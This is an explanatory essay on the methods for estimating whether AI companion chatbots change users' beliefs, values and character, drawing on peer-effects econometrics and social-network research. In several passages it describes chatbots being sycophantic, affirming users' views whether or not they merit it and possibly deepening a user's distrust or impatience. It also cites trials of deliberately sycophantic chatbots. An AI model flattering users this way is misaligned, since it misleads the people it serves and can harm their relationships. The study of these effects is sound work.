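# Identifying the Long-Run Influence of AI Companions on Users' Character and Beliefs

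## What it means for a chatbot to change someone's values

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person talks to repeatedly about personal matters, whether it is sold for that purpose, like Replika, or is a general assistant, like ChatGPT. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether months of such conversation change what people believe, what they care about and how they treat others. The question is hard to answer because people choose whether and how much to talk to a chatbot, and the chatbot adjusts to them as they talk.

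In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman starts talking to a chatbot every evening after work, mostly about her day and the people in it. A year later she is less patient with her friends, and they have noticed. When a friend retells the story of a breakup for the third time, she cuts short a call she would once have sat through.

One explanation is that the chatbot has influenced her. It never interrupts or needs anything back, and her friends have come to seem like hard work by comparison. A respondent to the US survey behind Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) called AI "endlessly patient and always polite". Talayeh Aledavood, who studied Replika users, argues in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that such support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". The Next Web (2026) reported that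 Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology researcher, expects patience to atrophy when people substitute AI for real conversation.

Another explanation is that her patience was already running out, because of a harder job or a low mood, and the same trouble led her to the chatbot. In that case, she would have become just as short with her friends even if she had never used it.

The chatbot may also have adapted to her. Suppose a researcher reads her chat logs and finds that she and the chatbot discuss her friends in the same exasperated terms. The chatbot may have copied this tone from her rather than introduced it. A chatbot with memory carries details from one session to the next, and many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to affirm a user's views whether or not the views merit it. Adaptation would explain the resemblance, but the change in her would still need a cause.

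Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, observe that when a user grows more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to the assistant because of it, or both. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions the assistant keeps endorsing the same account. The assistant could at first only reflect the user's distrust and later become a cause of it.

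Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend on the definition. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon University's figure in May was 27% of adult internet users, but it included people who chat with an AI for amusement. In Britain, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) and found that 33% had turned to AI during the previous year for company, social contact or emotional support. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The woman in the example belongs to a small minority, though 4% of British adults is roughly two million people.

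### Opinions, beliefs, values and character

An opinion, which psychologists usually call an attitude, concerns a particular issue or object. The woman might come to think that friends should not expect a same-day reply. Most persuasion research measures opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for instance, tracked support for a universal basic income.

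A user might come to believe that one friend cancels far more often than the others do. This is a belief about facts, so evidence can settle it, at least in principle. If the friend does cancel that often, a chatbot that helped the user notice has corrected her view.

Values are broader. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz describes them as desirable goals that transcend specific actions and situations and that people order by importance. He identifies ten, including security, achievement and benevolence (concern for the welfare of people close to oneself). He holds that people everywhere share these ten, so a change in someone's values is normally a change in how they rank them. The woman's values have changed if she now ranks benevolence below her own enjoyment, and this should show in how she treats her family and colleagues as well as in her phone calls with friends.

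Character consists of lasting dispositions to feel and act in certain ways, such as honesty, humility or patience. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) distinguishes traits, which describe what people are like, from values, which are the things people find important. People also cite their values to justify what they do, while a trait can at most explain it. So the woman may have lost patience with her friends while still caring about them as much as ever, and a questionnaire about values would not detect that change.

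Philosophers dispute whether most people have character traits in a strong sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), Gilbert Harman and John Doris accept that people behave stably when the same kind of situation recurs, but deny that most people behave consistently across different kinds of situation. They cite a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a woman scream and fall in the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those who sat beside a stranger who did nothing. Critics answer that fear of embarrassment explains the result, or that such experiments reveal little about compassion. Whichever side is right, the claim that a user has become a less patient person is much larger than the claim that she has become less patient with her friends, and it needs evidence from several parts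 of her life.

### Momentary and lasting shifts

All four of these can change for an hour and then change back. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found in an experiment that talking to a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns. The values a person applies in a particular judgement depend on context, while their overall ranking of values generally changes slowly. A temporary shift can still matter a good deal if the person makes a decision while it lasts.

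Research from before chatbots gives some sense of what it takes to change values lastingly. Steinert reports that Finnish students gave more weight to security after the attacks of September 2001, but only briefly. Longer-lasting changes followed upheavals such as emigrating from Poland to Britain, but five or six years after communism collapsed in Central and Eastern Europe, researchers could not find a significant shift in people's values. One deliberate intervention, however, in which participants in effect persuaded themselves, raised the importance they placed on benevolence for up to a month.

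There is no agreed threshold for when a change counts as lasting rather than momentary. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) uses "lasting" for shifts that were still present after 14 days. That is long enough to rule out an effect that fades soon after the conversation, but not to show whether the shifts persist for months or years. The shifts were also in people's moral judgements, which are closer to opinions than to a ranking of broad goals. For the woman in the example, a reasonable test would be how she treats her friends after several weeks away from the chatbot.

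### Influence as a counterfactual

To claim that the chatbot changed her is to compare two versions of the same year. In one she talks to the chatbot every evening. In the other she does not, and everything else about her starts out the same. Write Y₁ for her patience at the end of the year with the chatbot and Y₀ for her patience at the end of the year without it. The chatbot's influence on her is the difference:

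influence = Y₁ − Y₀

The version that did not happen is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it, because she lived only one of the two years.

If the chatbot wore down a user's patience, her patience after using it (Y₁) is lower than it would have been without it (Y₀). If her patience would have declined just as much anyway, Y₁ and Y₀ are equal, even though she now differs from non-users and from herself a year ago. When the outcome is her views instead, Y₁ and Y₀ are also equal if the chatbot merely adopted those views, however closely she and the chatbot agree in the logs.

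The definition also covers influence that a before-and-after comparison would miss. Suppose her patience had not changed over the year, but without the chatbot she would have confided in a candid friend, who would have persuaded her to be more patient. Then the chatbot influenced her by preventing that change.

Personal testimony cannot establish Y₀, the outcome without the chatbot. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, includes one participant who quit a religion and another whose marriage improved, and presents both changes as tangible effects of the chatbot. The chatbot may well have caused them, but people also leave religions and repair marriages without chatbots, and these two might have done so in the same year anyway.

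### How researchers estimate what they cannot observe

Since Y₀ is missing for every user, researchers take the mean outcome in a group with the exposure and subtract the mean in a group without it. This requires the two groups to be comparable, which is difficult to ensure.

Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. Loneliness might drive people to a chatbot and also make them less patient with their friends, so users would look less patient than non-users even if the chatbot had no effect. Li and colleagues point to a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which people who used a chatbot more had worse outcomes, while the randomly assigned conditions made no significant difference. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this link does not show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

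Random assignment deals with confounding by letting chance decide who gets the exposure. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which patients at a large public hospital in China could consult a chatbot before seeing the doctor, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Both groups should therefore have had similar proportions of anxious patients and well-informed patients. The outcomes were prescriptions and tests, not values, but the same reasoning applies to values.

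Chen and colleagues compared everyone who had access to the chatbot with everyone who did not, although only 17% of the patients with access used it. The result is an intention-to-treat effect, the average difference between groups as assigned, regardless of whether people followed their assignment. Access lowered the chance of receiving a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 87%. Comparing only the users with the control group would have reintroduced confounding, since younger, male and employed patients were more likely to use the chatbot.

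Chen and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect of using the chatbot from the effect of having access to it. An instrument changes exposure, affects the outcome in no other way, and is unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Here, that requires assuming that access had no effect on patients who ignored it. If 17% of the patients produced the whole drop of 4.6 points, the drop among them was 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points. That estimate applies to patients who use a chatbot when a hospital offers one, and it may not apply to the other 83%.

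Unlike prescriptions, patience has no natural unit. Researchers therefore often report a standardised effect, written d, which is the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome (a measure of how widely people vary). In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to three weeks of conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, which gives d = 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. This is the closest experimental evidence to the opening case, but it is not very close, because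 being less satisfied with other people is different from being less patient with them, and the participants spent no less time socialising.

### Five effects that are easy to confuse

An estimand is the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, defined by which people it compares, on what outcome and when. *What Is Your Estimand?* urges researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". The question "do chatbots change people?" can refer to at least five estimands, and an answer that is correct for one can be wrong for another.

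The access effect is the effect of having any chatbot rather than none. People without access are now hard to find, so Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of removing access in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and blocked more than thirty AI assistants, for fourteen days in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. These participants had already built habits around chatbots, so introducing chatbots to newcomers may not have the opposite effect. Most of them also used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is only indirect evidence about companions.

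The dose effect compares heavier with lighter use among people who all use a chatbot. "Heavier" can mean more minutes per day or a longer history of use. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more during a break from ChatGPT among participants with older accounts, but minutes per day did not predict the size of the drop. However, participants chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

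The disposition effect compares one kind of chatbot with another, such as the sycophantic and neutral versions that Ibrahim and colleagues built. It can be large when the access effect is zero. Suppose three-quarters of users have an agreeable chatbot that lowers their patience by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and one-quarter have a challenging chatbot that raises it by 12. The average effect of access is

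0.75 × (−4) + 0.25 × (+12) = 0

while the difference between the two dispositions is 16 points. A study of access would find nothing, although every single user had changed. Something close to this happened in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, where the same people became more lenient or stricter depending on which way the chatbot argued. Pooling the two directions would tend to cancel them out. The access effect also belongs to a particular moment, because a company that makes its chatbot more agreeable changes the weights in the sum without anyone gaining or losing access.

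If two chatbots both lower users' patience by 5 points, the disposition effect (the difference between them) is zero, and a trial without a no-chatbot group would not detect the harm. Findings also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that sought a relationship with the user produced more attachment than chatbots that avoided one, but there was no discernible difference in psychosocial health.

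The replacement effect is the effect of time with a chatbot compared with that of the human contact it displaces. If the woman's evening conversations replaced television, her friends lost nothing, but if they replaced phone calls, she also lost an hour of practice at listening, which is part of the chatbot's effect on her. Zhao and colleagues found signs that chatbots displace some human contact. When participants in the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to other people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Measuring the replacement effect directly would require assigning some people to a chatbot and others to a human conversation partner, since people blocked from using a chatbot can fill the time with anything.

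Finally, the society-wide effect is the difference between a world in which everyone uses a chatbot and one in which nobody does. Trials that assign individuals to groups usually assume that one person's exposure doesn't affect anyone else, which is doubtful because friends influence each other. If the woman's impatience makes a friend in the control group less patient too, the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial understates the harm. Norms could also change if enough people came to see a long complaint as something to take to a chatbot.

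Chen and colleagues tested for this kind of spillover in their hospital experiment. They randomly assigned some doctors to see a mixture of patients with and without access to the chatbot, and others to see only patients without access. Patients without access fared the same under both sets of doctors, which suggests that the doctors did not change their habits. But only half of the patients in the mixed group had access, and 17% of those used it, so about one patient in twelve arrived having consulted the chatbot. With use that low, the experiment cannot show whether doctors, or friends, would stay the same if nearly everyone consulted a chatbot.

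## Why friends resemble each other: selection, homophily and the reflection problem

Friends often share opinions, habits and a religion. Their influence on one another may explain only part of this likeness, and economists, sociologists and statisticians have spent decades trying to measure how much. Comparing people who talk to a chatbot with people who don't raises the same difficulties.

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts with a question that parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A boy called Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him. He might also say yes because he and Joey met through a love of roller coasters, and both are thrill-seekers who would jump anyway. Or the bridge they are standing on might be falling down, so jumping is sensible. Restraining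 Joey would help stop Ian from jumping only if Ian would jump because of Joey's example.

If the woman with the chatbot was already losing patience before she first used it, her case is an example of selection. Selection also complicates the study of how people influence each other. A rowing team may teach its members discipline, but a sport that trains at dawn also attracts people who are already disciplined.

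Homophily is the tendency to seek out partners who already resemble oneself. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because injuries have recently forced both to give up competitive running. Pat soon gains weight, and Lee gains weight a few months later. The injuries caused both the friendship and the weight gain, but to an outsider Lee would appear to be following Pat.

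Shared surroundings can produce the same sequence. In another of Ogburn's examples, Cam and Sam move to a neighbourhood where fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam starts eating fast food at once. Sam takes the bus to a distant grocery store until winter and final exams arrive, then starts eating fast food too. Again the second friend gains weight after the first, although neither influenced the other.

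Even when influence is real, it can run in both directions. Two flatmates who complain to each other every night may each make the other more cynical. Their resemblance does not show how much each influenced the other, or whether they would have become cynical anyway. A chatbot that adapts to its user creates a similar feedback loop.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski gave the two-way case its standard treatment in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working paper that became a journal article in 1993. He separates two ways a group can affect its members. A teenager may be more likely to leave school because many classmates are leaving, which he calls an endogenous effect. The teenager may also be more likely to leave because of the classmates' family backgrounds, whatever the classmates themselves do. He calls this an exogenous effect, and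 sociologists call it a contextual effect.

Economists usually put both into the linear-in-means model, which Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model*, describe as arguably the most popular model of peer effects. For person i in a group of friends,

y_i = a + b·ȳ + c·x_i + d·x̄ + e_i

Let y_i be how devout a person is as an adult, and x_i how devout that person's childhood household was. Bars mark averages over the group. The coefficient c is the effect of a person's own upbringing, and b is the effect of the group's average devotion, which is influence in the ordinary sense. The coefficient d is the effect of the friends' upbringing, which could arise if devout parents took their children's friends along to services. The constant is a, and e_i stands for everything else. The model assumes that e_i is unrelated to anyone's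 upbringing, and in a large group it averages out to zero.

The difficulty is that ȳ is made of the same people's devotion that the equation is meant to explain. Averaging both sides over the group gives

ȳ = a + b·ȳ + (c + d)·x̄

and solving for the group mean, with b below 1, gives

ȳ = [a + (c + d)·x̄] / (1 − b)

So the group's average devotion depends only on its average upbringing. Putting this back into the first equation removes ȳ altogether:

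y_i = a/(1 − b) + c·x_i + [(bc + d)/(1 − b)]·x̄ + e_i

With unlimited data on unlimited groups, a researcher could estimate three numbers from this equation: the constant, the coefficient on a person's own upbringing, and the coefficient on the group's average upbringing. But there are four unknowns. The own-upbringing coefficient gives c directly, while b and d appear only in the combination (bc + d)/(1 − b). Suppose c = 1 and the coefficient on the group's average upbringing also turns out to be 1. At least three quite different social worlds fit:

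- In an imitation world, b = 0.5 and d = 0, and (0.5 + 0)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.
- In a mixed world, b = 0.2 and d = 0.6, and (0.2 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 1.
- In a family world, b = 0 and d = 1, and (0 + 1)/(1 − 0) = 1.

In the imitation world friends copy each other's devotion and their families are irrelevant, while in the family world nobody copies anybody. The constant can't distinguish the three worlds, because a is also unknown. If a were 5, 8 and 10 in the three worlds, the constant would be 10 in each.

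The worlds would still respond differently to a change. Suppose a preacher directly raises everyone's devotion by one point. In the imitation world, each person then responds to the others' rise, and the total increase is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points. In the mixed world it is 1.25 points, and in the family world it stays at 1. Two researchers with identical data could therefore make forecasts that differ by a factor of two.

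The data can still show that friends matter in some way. If the coefficient on the group's average upbringing is not zero, then b and d cannot both be zero. However, this inference depends on the assumption about e_i. If devout people choose devout friends for reasons that x_i does not capture, or if the whole group lives near a lively church, the coefficient can differ from zero even when friends do not matter.

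Manski's working paper uses a simpler model, without the contextual term d, and still finds that influence is hard to recover. One reason is that a researcher has to know whom people compare themselves with, and behaviour alone cannot show this. Suppose a researcher observes students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit the claim that students simply mirror their group and that ability has no direct effect. If the assumption is instead that they compare themselves with everyone of the same ethnicity, the same data will fit the claim that the group's achievement has no effect.

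### Hidden likeness between friends

Data on particular pairs of friends, followed for years, look more promising than group averages, since a cause has to come before its effect. But Shalizi and Thomas show that such data cannot in general separate influence, which they call contagion, from homophily on traits that nobody has measured. Their argument rests on a chain of causes that runs through the friendship itself:

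Joey jumped last year ← Joey is a thrill-seeker → they are friends ← Ian is a thrill-seeker → Ian jumps this year

Each arrow points from a cause to its effect. No arrow runs from Joey's jump to Ian's, so Joey has no influence on Ian here. Thrill-seekers befriend each other, so a boy's taste for thrills is a good guide to his friend's, though it is no guide to that of a boy picked at random. If Joey jumped last year, he is probably a thrill-seeker, so his friend Ian is probably one too and is likely to jump this year.

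The friendship is a collider, the statistical term for a common effect of two causes. Looking only at cases where the common effect is present creates an association between its causes. Ogburn points out that any study of pairs of friends does this, because it leaves out the pairs who never became friends.

Researchers usually try to solve this problem by controlling for both friends' earlier outcomes, on the theory that their similarity at that point captures whatever brought them together. This fails in the example of Pat and Lee. If both were slim in September, a regression that controls for their September weight treats them like any other two slim students, although their injuries were already pushing them toward weight gain. In the bridge example, Ian's taste for thrills affects what he does this year directly, as well as through what he did last year, so controlling for last year's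 behaviour removes only part of the confounding. Ogburn adds that similarity also affects how close two people become and how long they stay friends, which earlier outcomes do not capture either.

More elaborate versions of the same approach do not help. Shalizi and Thomas find that the confounding path stays open when the friendship can change over time, when the analyst adds a third person, and when every relationship between variables is linear. To close it, researchers must measure every aspect of the hidden trait that affects the outcome, or every aspect that affects who befriends whom. That may be feasible for an infectious disease, but Ogburn thinks it is nearly impossible for weight, because a friendship could rest on a shared love of sugary snacks or on admiration for the same celebrity.

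Copying between friends can also make a stable trait appear to affect people's opinions, which is a problem for surveys that ignore friendship. In one of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people of two types mostly befriend their own type. Everyone's first choice is made by coin flip, and then one person at a time copies a randomly chosen friend. A person's type has no effect on the choice. Yet after some time the two types differed markedly in what they chose, and someone running a regression would have concluded that type affects choice. The association even changed direction within a single run. If a survey finds a link between a stable trait and an opinion, the link may be due only to copying among similar people.

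### The dispute over contagious obesity

The best-known argument about why friends resemble each other concerns body weight. The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and its staff kept handwritten sheets listing each participant's relatives and a close friend who would know where to find them. Christakis and Fowler used those sheets to map a network of 12,067 people over 32 years, as they describe in *Social Contagion Theory* (2011). *Analytic Advances in Social Networks and Health in the Twenty-First Century* calls their Framingham work arguably the most influential in its field since 2000.

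Their first paper, in 2007, reported that when someone a person had named as a friend became obese, that person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 6% to 123%. If the two had named each other, the increase was 171% (59% to 326%). If only the friend had named the person, the increase was 13%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The analysis controlled for whether each of them had been obese at the previous examination.

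Christakis and Fowler took this asymmetry as evidence of influence. They reasoned that if a new fast food restaurant had made both friends gain weight, the association should be equally strong regardless of which friend had named the other, whereas influence should come mainly from the friend someone looks up to.

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tried similar methods on things that friends are unlikely to pass on. They used a national survey of American adolescents, with between 4,300 and 5,400 participants in each analysis. Adolescents whose friend had acne had 1.62 times the odds of having it themselves, and the corresponding figure for headaches was 1.47. Each extra inch in a friend's height was associated with nearly a fifth of an inch in the adolescent's own. All three associations shrank and lost statistical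 significance once the analysis adjusted for surroundings.

The paper's abstract describes the acne and headache results as significant, but their confidence intervals (0.91 to 2.89 and 0.93 to 2.33) include 1, which would mean no association. The height result is clear, and height cannot spread between friends, so the method can find contagion where there is none. That is a reason to doubt the obesity result, but it is not evidence that obesity does not spread.

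According to *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis* (Lyons, 2010), Christakis and Fowler replied that their critics' results were statistically insignificant. They also offered a simulation in which homophily did not bias their estimates. In the Yale Daily News article *Are your friends making you fat?* (2009), Christakis accepted that homophily and shared surroundings contribute to clusters in networks but maintained that the analysis had accounted for them.

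Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, had already replied to an earlier paper in which Cohen-Cole and Fletcher questioned the obesity finding itself. They argued that the critics had not refuted the Framingham estimates, which fell inside the confidence intervals of all five of the critics' analyses. They suggested that headaches might really spread, since people may imitate each other's complaints. They also reported the same asymmetry among the adolescents. A one-unit rise in a named friend's body mass index went with a rise of 0.033 in the namer's, against 0.002 in the other direction. But each estimate had a standard error of 0.014, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

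Lyons makes the same criticism of Framingham. The interval around the 13% estimate seems to run from −28% to 68%, which includes 57%, and the interval around 57% includes 13%. The data therefore do not show that the two directions differ. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between 13% and the 171% for mutual friends, because those intervals barely overlap.

Homophily could explain that gap too. Suppose Pat names Lee as a friend because Lee is the only other injured runner Pat knows. Lee goes to a support group for injured runners and names Lou, who has exactly the same injury. Lee is the person most like Pat, but Lou resembles Lee more than Pat does. If people name whoever resembles them most, they will be more like the friends they name than like the people who name them. Lyons shows that pairs who name each other will tend to be the most alike. Homophily can therefore produce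 the same ranking as the Framingham estimates without any influence. Shared surroundings can do so too, if people befriend their nearest neighbours.

Shalizi and Thomas confirmed by simulation that asymmetry can arise without influence. They simulated 400 people who did not influence each other but had a hidden trait that affected both their friendships and how their outcomes changed over time. Each person named one friend. Over 5,000 runs, the same direction had the larger estimated effect about 77% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without bias. Controlling for more of the past reduced the difference but did not remove it.

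Fowler and Christakis found that the association between friends was no weaker when they lived hundreds of miles apart, and that there was no association between next-door neighbours. They took this as evidence against shared surroundings as the explanation, which seems reasonable for local causes such as restaurants. Lyons replies that influence should weaken when friends rarely see each other, so an association that does not weaken with distance looks more like homophily.

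By 2011 the two sides were closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. Christakis and Fowler wrote that their model assumes no homophily beyond the traits they had measured, and that controlling for a friend's earlier weight does not deal with shared surroundings. Lyons allowed that the world may work as they say. They still disagreed about how much an estimate is worth when it rests on an assumption nobody can check. For obesity in Framingham, the estimate seems to make influence a reasonable hypothesis but to give little idea of its size.

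### Friends of friends

In 2009, the economists Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin proposed a way around the reflection problem that needs no experiment. It uses friends of friends. Suppose Anna names Ben as her only friend, Ben names Carla, and Anna has never met Carla. Carla's devout upbringing may make Ben more devout, and Ben may then make Anna more devout. Because Anna doesn't know Carla, Carla's upbringing affects Anna only through Ben, so it can serve as an instrument for Ben's devotion.

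The linear-in-means model shows why this works. Along the chain from Anna to Ben to Carla, the effect of Ben's upbringing on Anna is bc + d, and the effect of Carla's upbringing on Anna is b(bc + d). Dividing the second by the first gives b. The three worlds that looked identical in a closed group now come apart:

| World (with c = 1) | Effect of friend's upbringing | Effect of friend's friend's upbringing | Ratio (b) |
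|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (b = 0.5, d = 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mixed (b = 0.2, d = 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Family (b = 0, d = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a closed group where everyone is everyone's friend, all these effects apply to the same average, so they add up. In the imitation world the sum is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, which comes to 1. The total is also 1 in the other two worlds, so we can't distinguish the three from group averages.

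The method assumes that friendships form independently of the unmeasured causes of the outcome. If Anna chose Ben, and Ben chose Carla, because all three are drawn to ritual, then Carla's upbringing is correlated with Anna's own temperament and is no longer a valid instrument. So the method can solve the reflection problem, but it doesn't correct for hidden homophily.

Recent work has found that friends-of-friends instruments are also often weak. Canen and Chadha show that they work only in moderately dense networks. In a sparse network, many people have no friends of friends, and in a dense one, most friends of friends are already direct friends, who add no new information. Sparse networks are common in practice. In a network of US legislators linked by where they studied, the typical member had no links, and the Framingham network has an average of 0.7 friendship ties per person. Canen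 and Chadha also re-examined a study of armed groups in the Second Congo War, which had used rainfall in the homelands of allies' allies and enemies' enemies as instruments. When they used methods that allow for weak instruments, the confidence intervals became much wider and included zero.

*Who Matters to Whom?* (Tchuente, 2026) observes that the instruments also become weak in tightly clustered networks, where the same few people are all connected to each other, as real friends often are. It also questions whether the average is the right measure of a person's friends, since people may respond most to their most impressive friend, or to their least impressive. If a group of friends follows one zealot, a model that uses the group's average devotion will misdescribe the influence, however good the instrument is.

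Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the reflection problem goes away if people respond to several reference groups rather than one. Miraldo, Propper and Rose (2021), in *Identification of Peer Effects using Panel Data*, instead rely on people who move between groups. They followed surgeons in English hospitals from 2000 to 2014 and estimated that surgeons did 5 percentage points more of their colorectal cancer operations by keyhole when their colleagues' underlying inclination to do so was one standard deviation higher. Their method allows for surgeons who favour keyhole surgery joining hospitals where their colleagues favour it too, as long as temporary changes in a surgeon's own practice do not prompt the moves. This condition is hard to meet for friendships, because people often change friends during a crisis that is also changing them in other ways.

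### Modelling friendship and behaviour together

The statistician Tom Snijders and his colleagues modelled friendships and behaviour together. Their actor-based models need at least two surveys of a whole network, such as every pupil in a school year, recording who is friends with whom and, say, how much each pupil smokes. The model divides the time between surveys into many small steps, at random moments, in which one pupil can make or drop a friendship, or smoke a little more or less. One set of weights governs how strongly pupils prefer friends like themselves, and another governs how strongly they change their behaviour to match their friends'. A computer simulates many possible histories and adjusts the weights until the simulated pupils resemble the real ones at the later survey.

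The model uses the order of events to separate selection from influence. If two smokers become friends, that counts toward selection, and if two existing friends come to smoke alike, that counts toward influence. Shalizi and Thomas rank this work among the most successful attempts to handle both at once, but note that it depends on strong assumptions about the mathematical form of people's choices and on the measured traits accounting for all the relevant similarity. Pat and Lee became friends before they grew alike in weight, so the model would wrongly attribute that similarity to influence unless someone had recorded their injuries.

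Another approach is to measure the effect of homophily instead of assuming that it is absent. Shalizi and Thomas single out a study of widowhood by Felix Elwert and Christakis, which compared wives with ex-wives. A man presumably chose both for similar reasons, but only his current wife's death should affect his health much. Any association between his death and his ex-wife's therefore estimates the effect of similarity alone, and a stronger association with his current wife's death suggests that her death itself affects his health. This assumes that the two women are equally similar to him, and the divorce is some reason to doubt that.

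### Angrist's critique

The economist Joshua Angrist argued in *The Perils of Peer Effects* (2014) that many estimates of peer influence are by-products of arithmetic. If a researcher regresses each person's outcome on their group's average outcome, with no other variables, the coefficient is always exactly 1. This follows from the definition of an average, so it holds even for groups of strangers.

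Adding people's background characteristics makes the problem harder to see. Suppose friends have no effect on each other, and each person's devotion simply equals that of the household they grew up in. Suppose also that people remember their childhood households imperfectly, so that half of the variation in their answers within each group is noise. The noise weakens the link between people's answers and their own devotion, so the coefficient on own upbringing falls from 1 to 0.5. In a large group the errors cancel out, so the group's average answer is accurate. A regression that includes both will then assign the missing 0.5 to the group average, and friends' upbringing will appear to matter. Questionnaires about values and character are noisy too, so studies that use them are particularly prone to finding this kind of false influence.

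Angrist concluded that the most convincing studies change a person's peers for reasons unrelated to that person's own characteristics. He also advised separating the people whose outcomes are studied from the people who might influence them. If a university assigns first-year students to roommates by lottery, for example, a researcher can use what roommates reported about their faith before they met to test whether students paired with a devout roommate become more devout. The lottery rules out homophily, and using the earlier report avoids the reflection problem, because the student cannot have affected it. Roommates still share a room, a corridor and neighbours, but the lottery ensures that these are no different, on average, for students with devout roommates than for the rest.

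## How the problem changes when the peer is a chatbot

Some obstacles to studying the influence of friends are smaller when the friend is a chatbot. A university can pair a student with a devout roommate, but it cannot decide how devout the roommate will be or give the same roommate to a thousand students. Researchers can do both with a chatbot. Other obstacles are larger, because in ordinary use a chatbot adapts to each user and millions of people talk to the same few models.

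### Who starts and who stays

Selection is at least as serious a problem with chatbots as it is with friends. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries and compared those who had used a chatbot for emotional support with those who had not. Users were more often aged 25 to 44, highly educated, and married or partnered. Non-users were more often non-religious, so a simple comparison might suggest that chatbots make people religious. The differences also vary by country, so an adjustment that works in one may fail in another. In the United States, non-users were more likely to be married, and in Germany, users were more likely to have stopped their education at high school.

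In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (2026), a survey of 361 people, Greenwood and Shang found that lonelier people and those more anxious about their close relationships were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than people. Such people may be drawn to chatbots, but because the survey took place at a single time, using chatbots could also have made other people seem harder to deal with.

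Users are selected a second time when some of them stop using the chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to be still using it (odds ratio 1.95). A study that recruits only long-term users will therefore overrepresent people who used the chatbot intensively from the start. However, intensive users were less likely to answer the second survey, as were people with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for this dropout, but no such correction can fully account for unmeasured reasons for dropping out.

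Selection is simpler in one respect than it is among friends. Friends choose each other, but a general-purpose chatbot is open to almost anyone who signs up, so a researcher needs to explain only the user's choice. A chatbot also has no life outside the conversation, so it and the user can't both be changed by the neighbourhood they live in, as Cam and Sam were when they gained weight. The user's circumstances can still affect the chatbot through her messages. If the woman from the opening example loses her job and writes about it every night, the job loss may make both her mood and the chatbot's replies gloomier.

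### Choosing and shaping an agreeable partner

People seem to like chatbots that agree with them, much as they like friends who do. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with a chatbot. They randomly instructed the chatbot to argue for or against, and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as warmer, more competent and more trustworthy. Supporting a proposal had a modest but clear correlation (0.29) with trusting the chatbot that argued for it. Similar personality had weaker effects, and introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did.

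These participants rated a chatbot assigned to them at random. But people also choose agreeable chatbots, as 54.6% of participants did in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.
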